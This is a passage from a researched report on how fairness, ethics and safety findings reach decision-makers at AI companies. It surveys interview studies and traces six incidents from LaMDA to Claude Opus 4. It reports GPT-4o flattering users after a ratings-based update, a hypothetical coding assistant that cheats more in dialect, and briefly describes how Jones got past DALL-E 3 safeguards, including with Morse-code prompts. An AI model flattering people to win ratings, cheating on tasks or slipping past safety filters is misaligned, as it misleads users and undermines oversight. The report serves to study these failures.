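| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the US | Interviews in late 2019, then a workshop | Participants recommended one another |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, including 4 machine learning staff with no ethics role | Interviews and about 40 hours of observation | Over 150 people contacted; many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements |
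| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 people at 8 companies, all in the US | Interviews from February to July 2023 | No legal or policy staff |
| Deng and colleagues | 23 people at 17 companies | 17 interviews and 5 workshops | Everyone already had experience of fairness work |

These studies are now partly out of date, because all the interviews took place before Anthropic hired its first welfare researcher and before California and the EU adopted their reporting rules for advanced models. None of the studies focused on staff who work on alignment or catastrophic risks. They also keep employers anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many participants worked at companies that build large language models. Findings about things all software companies have, such as launch dates and performance reviews, probably carry over best.

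### Working without authority

Ethics staff could usually look for a problem and measure it, but someone else decided whether to fix it. In most of the cases that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about, the product team made that decision. One scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines, joined an important launch three months before the release date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

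Disagreements sometimes ended in compromise. One ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product because people could misuse them. The product team kept the feature, which it saw as a selling point, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Several participants thought it was right for them only to supply information, and one pointed out that product managers also have to consider cost and usefulness.

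Ethics staff depended on product teams even to learn what was being built. The teams that cooperated tended to include someone with a personal interest in ethics and some spare time. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. That is a sensible use of a small team's time, but it means the least interested teams may get the least scrutiny. Some product teams also did not give ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what customers used, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect the system's outputs.

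Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to generalise from, but managers who don't know such a team exists can't send it their findings.

A director at one large company told interviewers he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. This looks very much like Westrum's fallacy of centrality, in which experts assume they would have heard of a problem if it existed.

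Reorganisations are especially hard on people who rely on personal contacts. One intern had three managers in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. A reorganisation can therefore interrupt the flow of findings even if the ethics team survives, because its contacts have moved.

### Proving that a harm did not happen

Participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said it was hard to keep their funding because they couldn't easily show that they had prevented a harm. A product manager can show that a new feature increased sales, but a prevented harm looks much the same as if there had never been any danger.

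The intern with three managers worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find proof that the platform caused harm in real life, strong enough to convince managers that they would lose more money by ignoring the problem than slowing the platform down. He never saw anyone produce such proof, partly because the company's data systems supported the work poorly. In effect, the company let growth continue unless the people who were worried could prove their case.

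Many of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed said their employers judged them on revenue, or on figures such as clicks and new users. Some who volunteered for responsible-AI work didn't know how to describe it in a performance review. A few companies had begun to reward this work, for example by giving credit for internal education.

When ethics workers recommended tools for checking fairness, engineers asked what score they needed to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no agreed standard to cite. Safety staff at labs can now answer that question for some risks because their companies have set thresholds for what counts as dangerous, but fairness staff mostly still can't.

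A product manager told Deng and colleagues that their team had started scoring models from 1 to 10, giving low scores to those without a fairness analysis, because engineers dislike low scores. Another practitioner found that figures from a fairness toolkit made it much easier to talk to data scientists, but admitted that they were often a poor guide to the actual harm. A team can end up improving a score without reducing the problem it was meant to measure.

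Teams may also dismiss a concern because it involves only a small share of users or content. An engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team resisted because it made up too small a share of content to affect the team's main goals. A fairness analyst who reported that the invented coding assistant cheats more often in dialect could easily meet the same objection, because so few of its sessions are in dialect.

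### Borrowing authority from lawyers, privacy teams and the press

Ethics staff therefore learned to describe their concerns as problems the company already cared about. Ahlawat and colleagues identify three common descriptions: legal risk, product fault, and public relations crisis. Describing a concern as a legal risk worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives.

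Deng and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had written a checklist to help product teams spot racial bias. The company had rejected it several times. But every product team already had to complete a privacy questionnaire before launch, so the data scientist added the fairness questions to that form with the privacy team's help, and no one had to persuade teams to fill it in. More people from other teams then asked to work on fairness.

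Other staff appealed to fear of bad publicity. Practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that they would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. One ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

This helps a concern reach someone with authority, but the concern can change on the way. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had worked on making systems explainable until the team switched to legal compliance. The participant felt the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for the people who used its products. A product manager who mainly worked on fairness said it was virtually impossible to start work on a problem that posed no near-term legal risk if fixing it would clearly make the product perform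 worse.

A quick response to a legal or public relations risk can also do harm. Before some public demonstrations, one company introduced a word blocklist that broke other systems. Another participant warned that blocking outputs mentioning certain identities can erase those groups from the results. A lawyer might well be satisfied with such blocking, but a fairness specialist would see the erasure as a new problem.

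The director of an AI lab could learn from the privacy questionnaire that adding a question about unexplained behaviour takes little work if a form already reaches every product team. But the form only helps if the person filling it in has noticed something. One expert told Deng and colleagues that some co-workers didn't know AI systems could cause representational harm, such as stereotyping a group. Those co-workers could have answered every question honestly and still missed such harm.

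### Who takes the risk

At many companies, noticing problems was partly unpaid work. Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to be released. One interviewee used the question "Whose job is this?" to describe the confusion when a new kind of concern came up.

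Raising a problem close to a launch could put a career at risk. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to discover a serious fault and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Others said that ethics work attracts people who have experienced discrimination, so those with the most to lose are often the ones who speak up. A woman of colour in the study by Deng and colleagues felt uncomfortable lecturing her coworkers about why fairness mattered.

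Later research has continued to examine who speaks up. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) examines how demographics affect ethical advocacy in software development. *Power and Play* (2024) studies how free people feel to criticise in their teams' discussions of AI ethics. It cites *It's about power* (2023), in which David Gray Widder and colleagues asked what ethical concerns software engineers have and what they feel they can do about them. The second question matters because an engineer who feels unable to act on a concern may never write it down.

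At the workshop that followed their interviews, Rakova and colleagues asked 13 small groups how an imaginary AI company could do better. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto a system without being overruled. They also saw that their proposals depended on one another. An open staff meeting, for instance, helps little if employees fear punishment for what they say there.

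A right to pause a release for a few days while someone independent reviews the evidence would be easier to defend than a veto that anyone can use and nobody can overrule. Such a veto would probably be unworkable at a large lab, where thousands of people see odd outputs every day. A right to pause would also put less pressure on individuals, since they would only have to show that a finding deserved a second look.

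### How separate the two research fields are

AI companies recruit many of their specialists from academic research. If fairness and safety researchers have not worked together before being hired, they may be less likely to recognise a finding that the other group would want.

Roytburg and Miller measured this separation through co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers whose main topic was neither, leaving 6,442. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its number of keywords from both lists. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between was mixed. They counted 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers.

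They scored authors in the same way and linked those who had written a paper together. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same field, which came to 83.1%. About 47% of links joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers and 17% joined one of each. If each researcher had kept the same number of links but chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half the links would have been within a field.

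The result is less clear for people who work on both subjects. Just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed score. The published percentages are consistent if Roytburg and Miller either left these authors out or assigned each to one side. In the first case, the 83.1% describes only the more specialised researchers.

The keywords are also rather imprecise. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a fairness paper that describes its validation could count as partly about safety. The study excludes preprints and company reports, where AI labs publish much of their safety research.

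Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They looked at the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who connect the whole network, rather than from anything specific to the two fields.

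Another of their results makes the divide look smaller. Of all pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, less than the 21.5% expected if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

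The specialists who connect the fields could still be very valuable to a company, because they know whom to ask. But co-authorship doesn't show how a company passes findings between teams, since colleagues can talk every day without publishing together, and former co-authors can work in departments that never share test results.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers write about the other field instead of whom they write with. They distinguish four forms of engagement:

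- **Radical confrontation**: researchers try to discredit the other field.
- **Disengagement**: they don't engage with its substance.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence**: they acknowledge its concerns but pursue a separate agenda.
- **Critical bridging**: they discuss real disagreements and look for problems to work on together.

They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model rate nearly all of them from 1 to 4 on how directly they engaged with the other field, and again on how far they combined the two fields' ideas. They classed the 95.4% of papers with low ratings on both as disengagement. The remaining 163 papers were split between coexistence (72), bridging (59) and confrontation (32).

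The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their rating also counts every specialist paper that has no reason to discuss the other field, such as one on a faster way to test image classifiers. The ratings are also uncertain, because the model and the human raters at first agreed only moderately. Agreement improved after the humans had read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings, so the later agreement is a weaker check.

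About a quarter of the bridging papers dealt with reward modelling, which means teaching a system what people prefer, compared with about a tenth of disengaged papers. In this area, safety researchers have a method and ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should learn. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness against attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. So a new employee from either field may already have thought about whose values a model reflects, but is much less likely to have seen a technical safety test combined with a comparison between groups, which is what's needed to test the coding assistant that cheats more often in dialect.

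Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational towards the other field (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were about twice as likely to show coexistence with it. A safety team that mentions fairness politely but never changes its tests could be harder to argue with than an openly hostile one, because it appears to agree.

### What counts as evidence, and what a company calls it

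Even if a finding reaches the right person, that person may not trust the method behind it. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about human research, which collects data directly from people through surveys, interviews, experiments or fieldwork. Participants broadly agreed that such research was valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines.

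This could affect what happens to a finding from outside the technical teams. Suppose interviews with 20 users suggest that a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it. A technical reviewer may see a small sample and ask for a benchmark, while a social scientist may think a benchmark would not capture the harm. Some technical participants themselves criticised their field for reducing complicated harms to a single score.

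The study provides little direct evidence about companies, since about 71% of the survey participants worked in universities and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, whose attendees are probably more open to the other field than most. The interviewees were probably also interested in human research already, so the real disagreement may be larger.

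Technical evidence is not always better checked than interview evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot review of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded only ten papers, so the pilot can't establish how common this is, but it is a reason not to assume that a safety team's numbers are more reliable than a fairness team's interviews.

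A company's public language may also influence which specialists people think to consult. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) analysed what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Of 424 articles on its website, only 16 contained any form of the word "ethics". In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. One announcement used the word only in a new compliance officer's former job title at Uber.

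Wilfley and colleagues found the language of ethics more often in OpenAI's research publications, where it appeared in 31 of the 180 they reviewed. The company evidently spoke differently to researchers than to the public. In Abbott's terms, its public language supported the safety field's claim to be the one that handles problems with AI, whatever work OpenAI's employees were doing.

Word counts can mislead, though. "Policy" appeared 143 times in OpenAI's articles in 2017, probably because researchers use the word for the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. An article can also discuss racial bias at length without using the word "ethics". The analysis therefore shows which label OpenAI preferred, but not how much it cared about fairness or which team would have received a complaint.

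### Thresholds, advice and decisions

One prediction drawn from Abbott and Vaughan was that a finding two teams could claim would go to the one with measured thresholds and a say over release. The interviews support this only in part. Fairness staff took their concerns to lawyers and privacy teams, who could impose requirements, and the concerns often changed to suit those requirements. But the data scientist who used the privacy form kept working on fairness and only relied on another team's authority. Product teams also made ethical decisions without consulting the ethics staff, despite having no better way to measure the problem, so a say over release seems to matter more than a measured threshold.

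No interviewee described a fairness team and a safety team competing for the same finding, which would be the most direct test. Researchers looking for such competition would have to interview both teams at one lab about the same cases. They should also interview welfare staff, because none of the four interview studies covers their experience of passing on findings.

The interviews support the prediction that advisers will record concerns without changing decisions more strongly than the history of the responsible-AI teams did. Participants at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that people inside the company had known before release about some of the faults in generative AI products, including faults that later dominated the news. Sometimes the product team had other priorities, and sometimes people thought they needed to see how the public used the system.

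But advice did sometimes change decisions. Companies with an established review process could require essential changes before release and schedule others for later. During elections or public unrest, ethics staff had much more freedom to alter a system, and one engineer's emergency measure led to a broader project on sensitive content. Advisory teams therefore seem to gain influence when their review is already compulsory or when the company is frightened.

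These accounts fit the commercial explanation well, since managers mostly knew about the problem and chose to launch anyway. However, interviews with ethics staff mainly uncover problems that ethics staff had noticed. The product managers who had never heard of a responsible-AI team may have seen other problems and filed them as bugs, but nobody interviewed them about those. Like leaks, the interviews are better at revealing findings that were debated and overruled than findings that were never debated.

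Interviews also can't show how often advice isn't followed. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. But an auditor whose clients ignored one recommendation in fifty would count towards that figure. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a better measure, which is how often someone approves an update that exceeds the limit on a bias test. A company could collect this almost automatically.

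## Six incidents traced from first sign to decision

No lab has published how often it approves an update that fails one of its own tests. But outsiders can trace a few findings through public documents, from the person who first noticed them to the people who decided what to do. Six such cases happened at five companies between 2021 and 2025. In five of them, the company rejected a warning, played it down or acted on it late. In the sixth, Anthropic tightened its safeguards before it knew whether it needed to.

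### LaMDA and the tester for bias

In 2021 Google was checking whether LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, was safe enough for public products. The people in charge had a long list of concerns but couldn't find anyone to test for one of them, bias. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the company's Responsible AI organisation, had invented an algorithm for reducing bias, so his manager lent him to the project for a quarter. He held many kinds of conversation with LaMDA and reported any problems to the team building it, which could then retrain the model. This account comes from Lemoine's recollection in a later interview with Futurism. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) also reports that he had signed up to look for discriminatory or hateful speech.

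During a conversation about religion, LaMDA produced text about its own rights and personhood, and Lemoine pressed further. Nobody had asked him to test for this, and Google had no team for it. BigDATAwire (2022) quotes him as saying he consulted outsiders, including Margaret Mitchell, to gather enough evidence "to merit escalation". In April 2022 he sent senior executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", with extracts from his conversations. The document was more careful than his later interviews. According to Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy*, he wrote that nobody could yet answer the question definitively but that it deserved to be taken seriously.

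Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim and dismissed it. Google said that ethicists and technologists reviewed it under the AI Principles and told Lemoine there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". The main argument, according to a spokesman, was that systems like LaMDA imitate the conversations found in millions of sentences and can talk fluently about anything. Lemoine recalled in a blog post, quoted by Dazed, that he was laughed at.

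On the evidence Lemoine presented, Google was probably right. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear because she had treated it like a robot. That explanation applies equally well to his own transcripts, in which LaMDA may have been telling him what he wanted to hear. He later tweeted that no scientific framework existed for deciding the question, that Google wouldn't let him and his colleagues build one, and that his view was based on his religious beliefs (Junkee, *No, Google’s Chatbot Isn’t Sentient, We’re Just Idiots*).

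Google also questioned Lemoine's standing. Its spokesman said that he was a software engineer, not an ethicist. This was boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since Lemoine worked in Responsible AI and Mitchell used to introduce him to newcomers as Google's conscience. However, when Mitchell read a shortened version of his document, she saw a computer program, not a person. Agüera y Arcas was not hostile to the general idea. Mitchell and Timnit Gebru complained in *We warned Google* that he had just described LaMDA in the Economist as an "artificial cerebral cortex".

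Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June for breaching confidentiality, after he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. It fired him on 22 July for violating employment and data security policies, according to Silva's *Google fires engineer for saying its AI has a soul*. Google said LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews (Fortune, 2022), but the company has never published a standard for what would count as evidence of sentience.

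Lemoine's own findings offer the most useful comparison. By his account, his reports of bias went straight to people who could retrain the model, while his report on sentience, about the same model, could go only to executives. This fits the idea that a finding needs an existing category, but bias was also much easier to demonstrate and repair.

Lemoine says he also raised a third problem. Google had trained LaMDA to help people with their needs, and the model tended to treat mental health as the most important need and psychoanalyse its users, which he thought was dangerous. This was probably his best warning, and labs now take the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users seriously, but few people remember it because his claim about sentience got most of the attention. He also says Google cancelled a product planned for autumn 2022 partly because of his safety concerns, though he is the only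 source for this.

### Two warnings about Microsoft's image generator

Before Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, the team tested Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to draw pictures from written descriptions. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes the team's 2022 memo. The team had found that naming an artist and a medium, such as painting or photography, was enough to get pictures almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. They argued mainly from the risk of complaints, bad publicity and damage to Microsoft's brand, much as the ethics workers in the interview studies had learned to do. They suggested blocking the names of living artists, or setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name.

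Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns and that the memo led to further work by its responsible-AI staff. Both accounts may be true, because the company didn't say what it had changed.

A year later Microsoft did block certain terms, after users made pictures that infringed Disney's rights, according to OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023). So blocking a name was technically easy. Disney can afford to sue, whereas most painters can't, and copyright generally doesn't protect a style anyway. This part of the story fits the commercial explanation well, because a specialist team saw the problem, measured it and proposed an inexpensive remedy, but the remedy would have made the product less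 attractive.

The second warning came from Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft who was testing image generators on his own initiative. On 1 December 2023 he told his managers that he had found a way round some of the safeguards in DALL-E 3, a newer version of the model. They asked him to report it to the company's internal security desk as well. He says he got a reply the same day, which GeekWire published. In it, the desk said that it monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts for cyber threats, that his report didn't seem to affect either, that he should tell OpenAI, and that the case was closed.

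The reply clearly shows the effect of a team's remit. The person who answered was correct that the problem didn't threaten the network, and probably handled dozens of reports that day. But Microsoft was selling a product built on the model, and the reply referred Jones to OpenAI. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. Five days later he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, and his manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers wanted it deleted. He deleted it, and says the lawyers never explained why.

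Microsoft and OpenAI both say they investigated and found that Jones's technique did not get past their safety filters. Jones disagreed, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But by then he had found a broader problem with Copilot Designer, as Microsoft's tool was now called. If he typed only "car accident", for example, it sometimes added a woman in underwear. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that DALL-E 3 could produce suggestive pictures, especially of women, from innocent requests. This was already an established responsible-AI problem, so nobody needed a new category for it.

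In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) describes reporting such problems to the Office of Responsible AI. The office's email address forwarded messages to five employees, and he received no tracking number. He then met a senior leader of Copilot Designer, who told him that the office did not forward reports to the product team. Microsoft has not confirmed Jones's recollection of that conversation. In February 2024 he also posted his concerns in an internal forum for senior leaders, where they received over 70,000 views.

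On 6 March he sent the letter to the board and another to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. Microsoft thanked him for his testing and said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels", according to O'Brien's *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024). Within two days the tool blocked several of the prompts he had complained about, including "pro choice", and refused to draw children with assault rifles. It still drew violent car crashes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft never withdrew the product. AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says that Jones still works at Microsoft and that OpenAI later thanked him for finding another fault, which let prompts in Morse code produce pictures that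 would have been refused in English.

If Microsoft could block those prompts in two days, it could have done so weeks earlier. Jones also told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already prevented many of the problems, so Microsoft's closest partner already had a better solution. Of the six cases, this one comes closest to showing an easy fix left undone because each group thought another was responsible, a pattern the commercial explanation doesn't predict.

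This example isn't clear-cut, though. Jones had asked for much more than a few blocked words. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool, or at least to warn users and change the Android app's rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+", all of which could have driven customers away. Senior managers had also met him by March, so they must have known about the problem. The fix was also crude, because blocking the phrase "pro-choice" stops people from making an ordinary poster for a pro-choice rally.

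### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI monitored the reaction over the weekend, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published that Friday, is an unusually frank account of how the company overrode its own testers.

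OpenAI trains the model partly by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, the company ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and experienced staff talked to it in what they called "vibe checks". Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

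Some staff who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company's rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it. Researchers elsewhere in OpenAI were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

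OpenAI launched the model because the automated tests looked good and the users in the A/B test liked it. The company has not named the person who decided. In its post-mortem, OpenAI says the decision was wrong and that the testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important".

A New York Times investigation in November 2025 suggested that the warning had been clearer than OpenAI described. According to employees, members of the Model Behavior team, which OpenAI later moved into Post Training, had said that the new version was too eager to validate people and had discussed its sycophancy in a separate Slack channel. The version had also done well in testing because users were more likely to return to it. The employees were recalling events from months earlier. OpenAI gave its account much sooner after the events, but a company explaining its own mistake has reason to describe the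 warning as vague.

OpenAI's staff also gave different explanations for the fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, blaming a system message (standing instructions that users don't see), while Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, thought the company had used the feedback without enough nuance. OpenAI could fix the first problem in an evening by rewriting the message, but the second concerns what it trains its models to pursue.

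The user ratings were misleading because people tend to like being praised, at least at first. The model's excessive praise therefore raised the score OpenAI used to judge the update. More A/B testing of the same kind would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Acting on a feeling is still difficult. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common during development and that testers can talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of those and 25% of the sound ones. Then only about one in seven of the updates that make testers uneasy has a serious fault (0.04 ÷ 0.2775 ≈ 14%). A manager who remembers the other six will learn to ignore the testers' unease. But 14% is almost three times the 5% risk for updates overall, which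 is surely enough to justify another week of testing when the existing model works well.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them exactly, and to add tests for sycophancy. It published sycophancy results with GPT-5 that August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and the version that OpenAI restored may have had a milder form of the same fault.

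### Rules that several departments approved at Meta

The problem at Meta was in a written policy, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in August 2025. The internal document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors which chatbot responses to accept when building and training the company's AI products. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and gave an example of a compliment to a shirtless eight-year-old that it classed as acceptable. It also allowed chatbots to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

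Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples involving children were mistakes that contradicted the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them. Meta removed them only after Reuters asked about them, as the *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* from Senator Markey's office also says. Meta had no comment on the passage about race.

The passages may have been approved by mistake. Approval by several departments is a weaker check than it sounds if each reads such a long document for its own purposes, with lawyers looking for liability and engineers asking whether contractors can apply the rules. Nobody outside Meta knows how the approvers divided the reading or whether any objected to these passages.

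Emails made public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico show that others objected to the wider plan before the chatbots' release in early 2024. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, who wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it was defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that played minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. In March, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls that would turn the chatbots off, but the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach was unwise.

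Notes from a meeting that February record that Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". According to another message, he opposed sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers and romantic use of underage characters by adults. Stone emphasised this message and accused the state of cherry-picking. The emails are real, but the filing contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, so his views come from other people's summaries. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* cites a further Reuters report that he had asked for more engaging chatbots because cautious ones seemed "boring".

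Child safety staff noticed the danger, identified it correctly, took responsibility for it and told people with authority. The division of labour worked, and executives overruled at least part of the advice, as the commercial explanation predicts. But nobody in the published messages asked for a chatbot that would flirt with an eight-year-old. Most likely, executives deliberately loosened the policy, and several departments then missed examples that went further than the executives intended.

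In January 2026, Meta blocked teenagers from using its AI companions until it had built a new version. CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026) reports the outcome of the state's case that August. The suit was largely about Facebook and Instagram, so the $567 million is a poor measure of the harm that chatbots did.

### Gemini's apologies as a looping bug

Google's Gemini case is the least documented, because everything known about it comes from users' screenshots and brief public replies. Duncan Haldane, a co-founder of the circuit design company JITX, was one of the users who posted examples of Gemini insulting itself in June 2025, and he wrote that he was becoming concerned about AI welfare. Assessing AI welfare was not part of his job, but he raised the question roughly two months before anyone at Google discussed the behaviour in public.

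Logan Kilpatrick then called it a looping bug and joked that Gemini was not having that bad a day. Google told Ars Technica that the problem affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that it had already released updates to address it. With hundreds of millions of users, even a rate below 1% can mean a very large number of disturbing conversations. Google hasn't said who diagnosed the bug, whether any safety researcher saw the reports, or how bad the problem would have had to be for someone to investigate further.

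Labeling the problem a loop explains why a model repeats a sentence but not why the sentence is about being a disgrace. In later experiments, Soligo and colleagues compared Google's open Gemma models with the Qwen and OLMo families before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw models were about equally prone to expressions of distress. The later training increased these expressions in Gemma and reduced them in the other two. The cause in Gemma was apparently in how Google trains its assistants, and an engineer who looked only for the loop would have had no reason to examine that training.

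Kilpatrick could still be right about Gemini, which is a different and larger set of models. A looping fault may have made an existing tendency much more visible. Google could also have investigated thoroughly and kept the results to itself.

### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections it had never used before. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required them for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

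In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. But it could not rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Under the policy, Anthropic had to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold, and the final decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan.

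Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related conversations, offered rewards to people who found ways around them, and made Opus 4's weights harder to steal. Anthropic called this level of protection provisional because it may have been unnecessary for Opus 4. It has used the same level for several later models.

Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, and nobody has published the internal discussion. The written threshold made the company act, but the company still had considerable control over how much it had to do, because it could change the rule. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that about a week before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirements for this level so that they no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

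### The cases side by side

In the table, "none known" means that no published document or statement contains one.

| Case | Who noticed, and their remit | Category it received | Who decided | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Lemoine, testing for bias | Unsupported claim, then a breach of confidentiality | A vice president and the head of Responsible Innovation | None known | Google rejected the claim and dismissed Lemoine |
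| Microsoft, artists' styles | Ethics and Society, advising designers | Risk to the brand | Not disclosed | None known | Launch with unspecified changes |
| Microsoft, harmful images | Jones, testing on his own initiative | Not a security threat; a matter for OpenAI | Security desk, then product leaders | Threat to Microsoft's network or accounts, at the first desk | Some prompts blocked after his letters became public |
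| GPT-4o | Expert testers, judging general behaviour | Tone and style | Not disclosed | None for sycophancy | Launch, then withdrawal within days |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Child safety staff, advising on policy | Child safety risk | Generative AI leaders, reportedly citing Zuckerberg | None known | Release; changes after press reports |
| Gemini | Users, with no remit | Looping bug | Not disclosed | None known | Updates to reduce the behaviour |
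| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's testers for weapons risks | Possible dangerous capability | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Inability to rule out the written danger level | Stricter safeguards from the first day |

Six cases cannot show how often labs mishandle findings, because nobody outside the companies knows how many unusual results they dealt with in the same years. Mishandling five would be an excellent record if the total were 10,000 and a dreadful one if it were 20.

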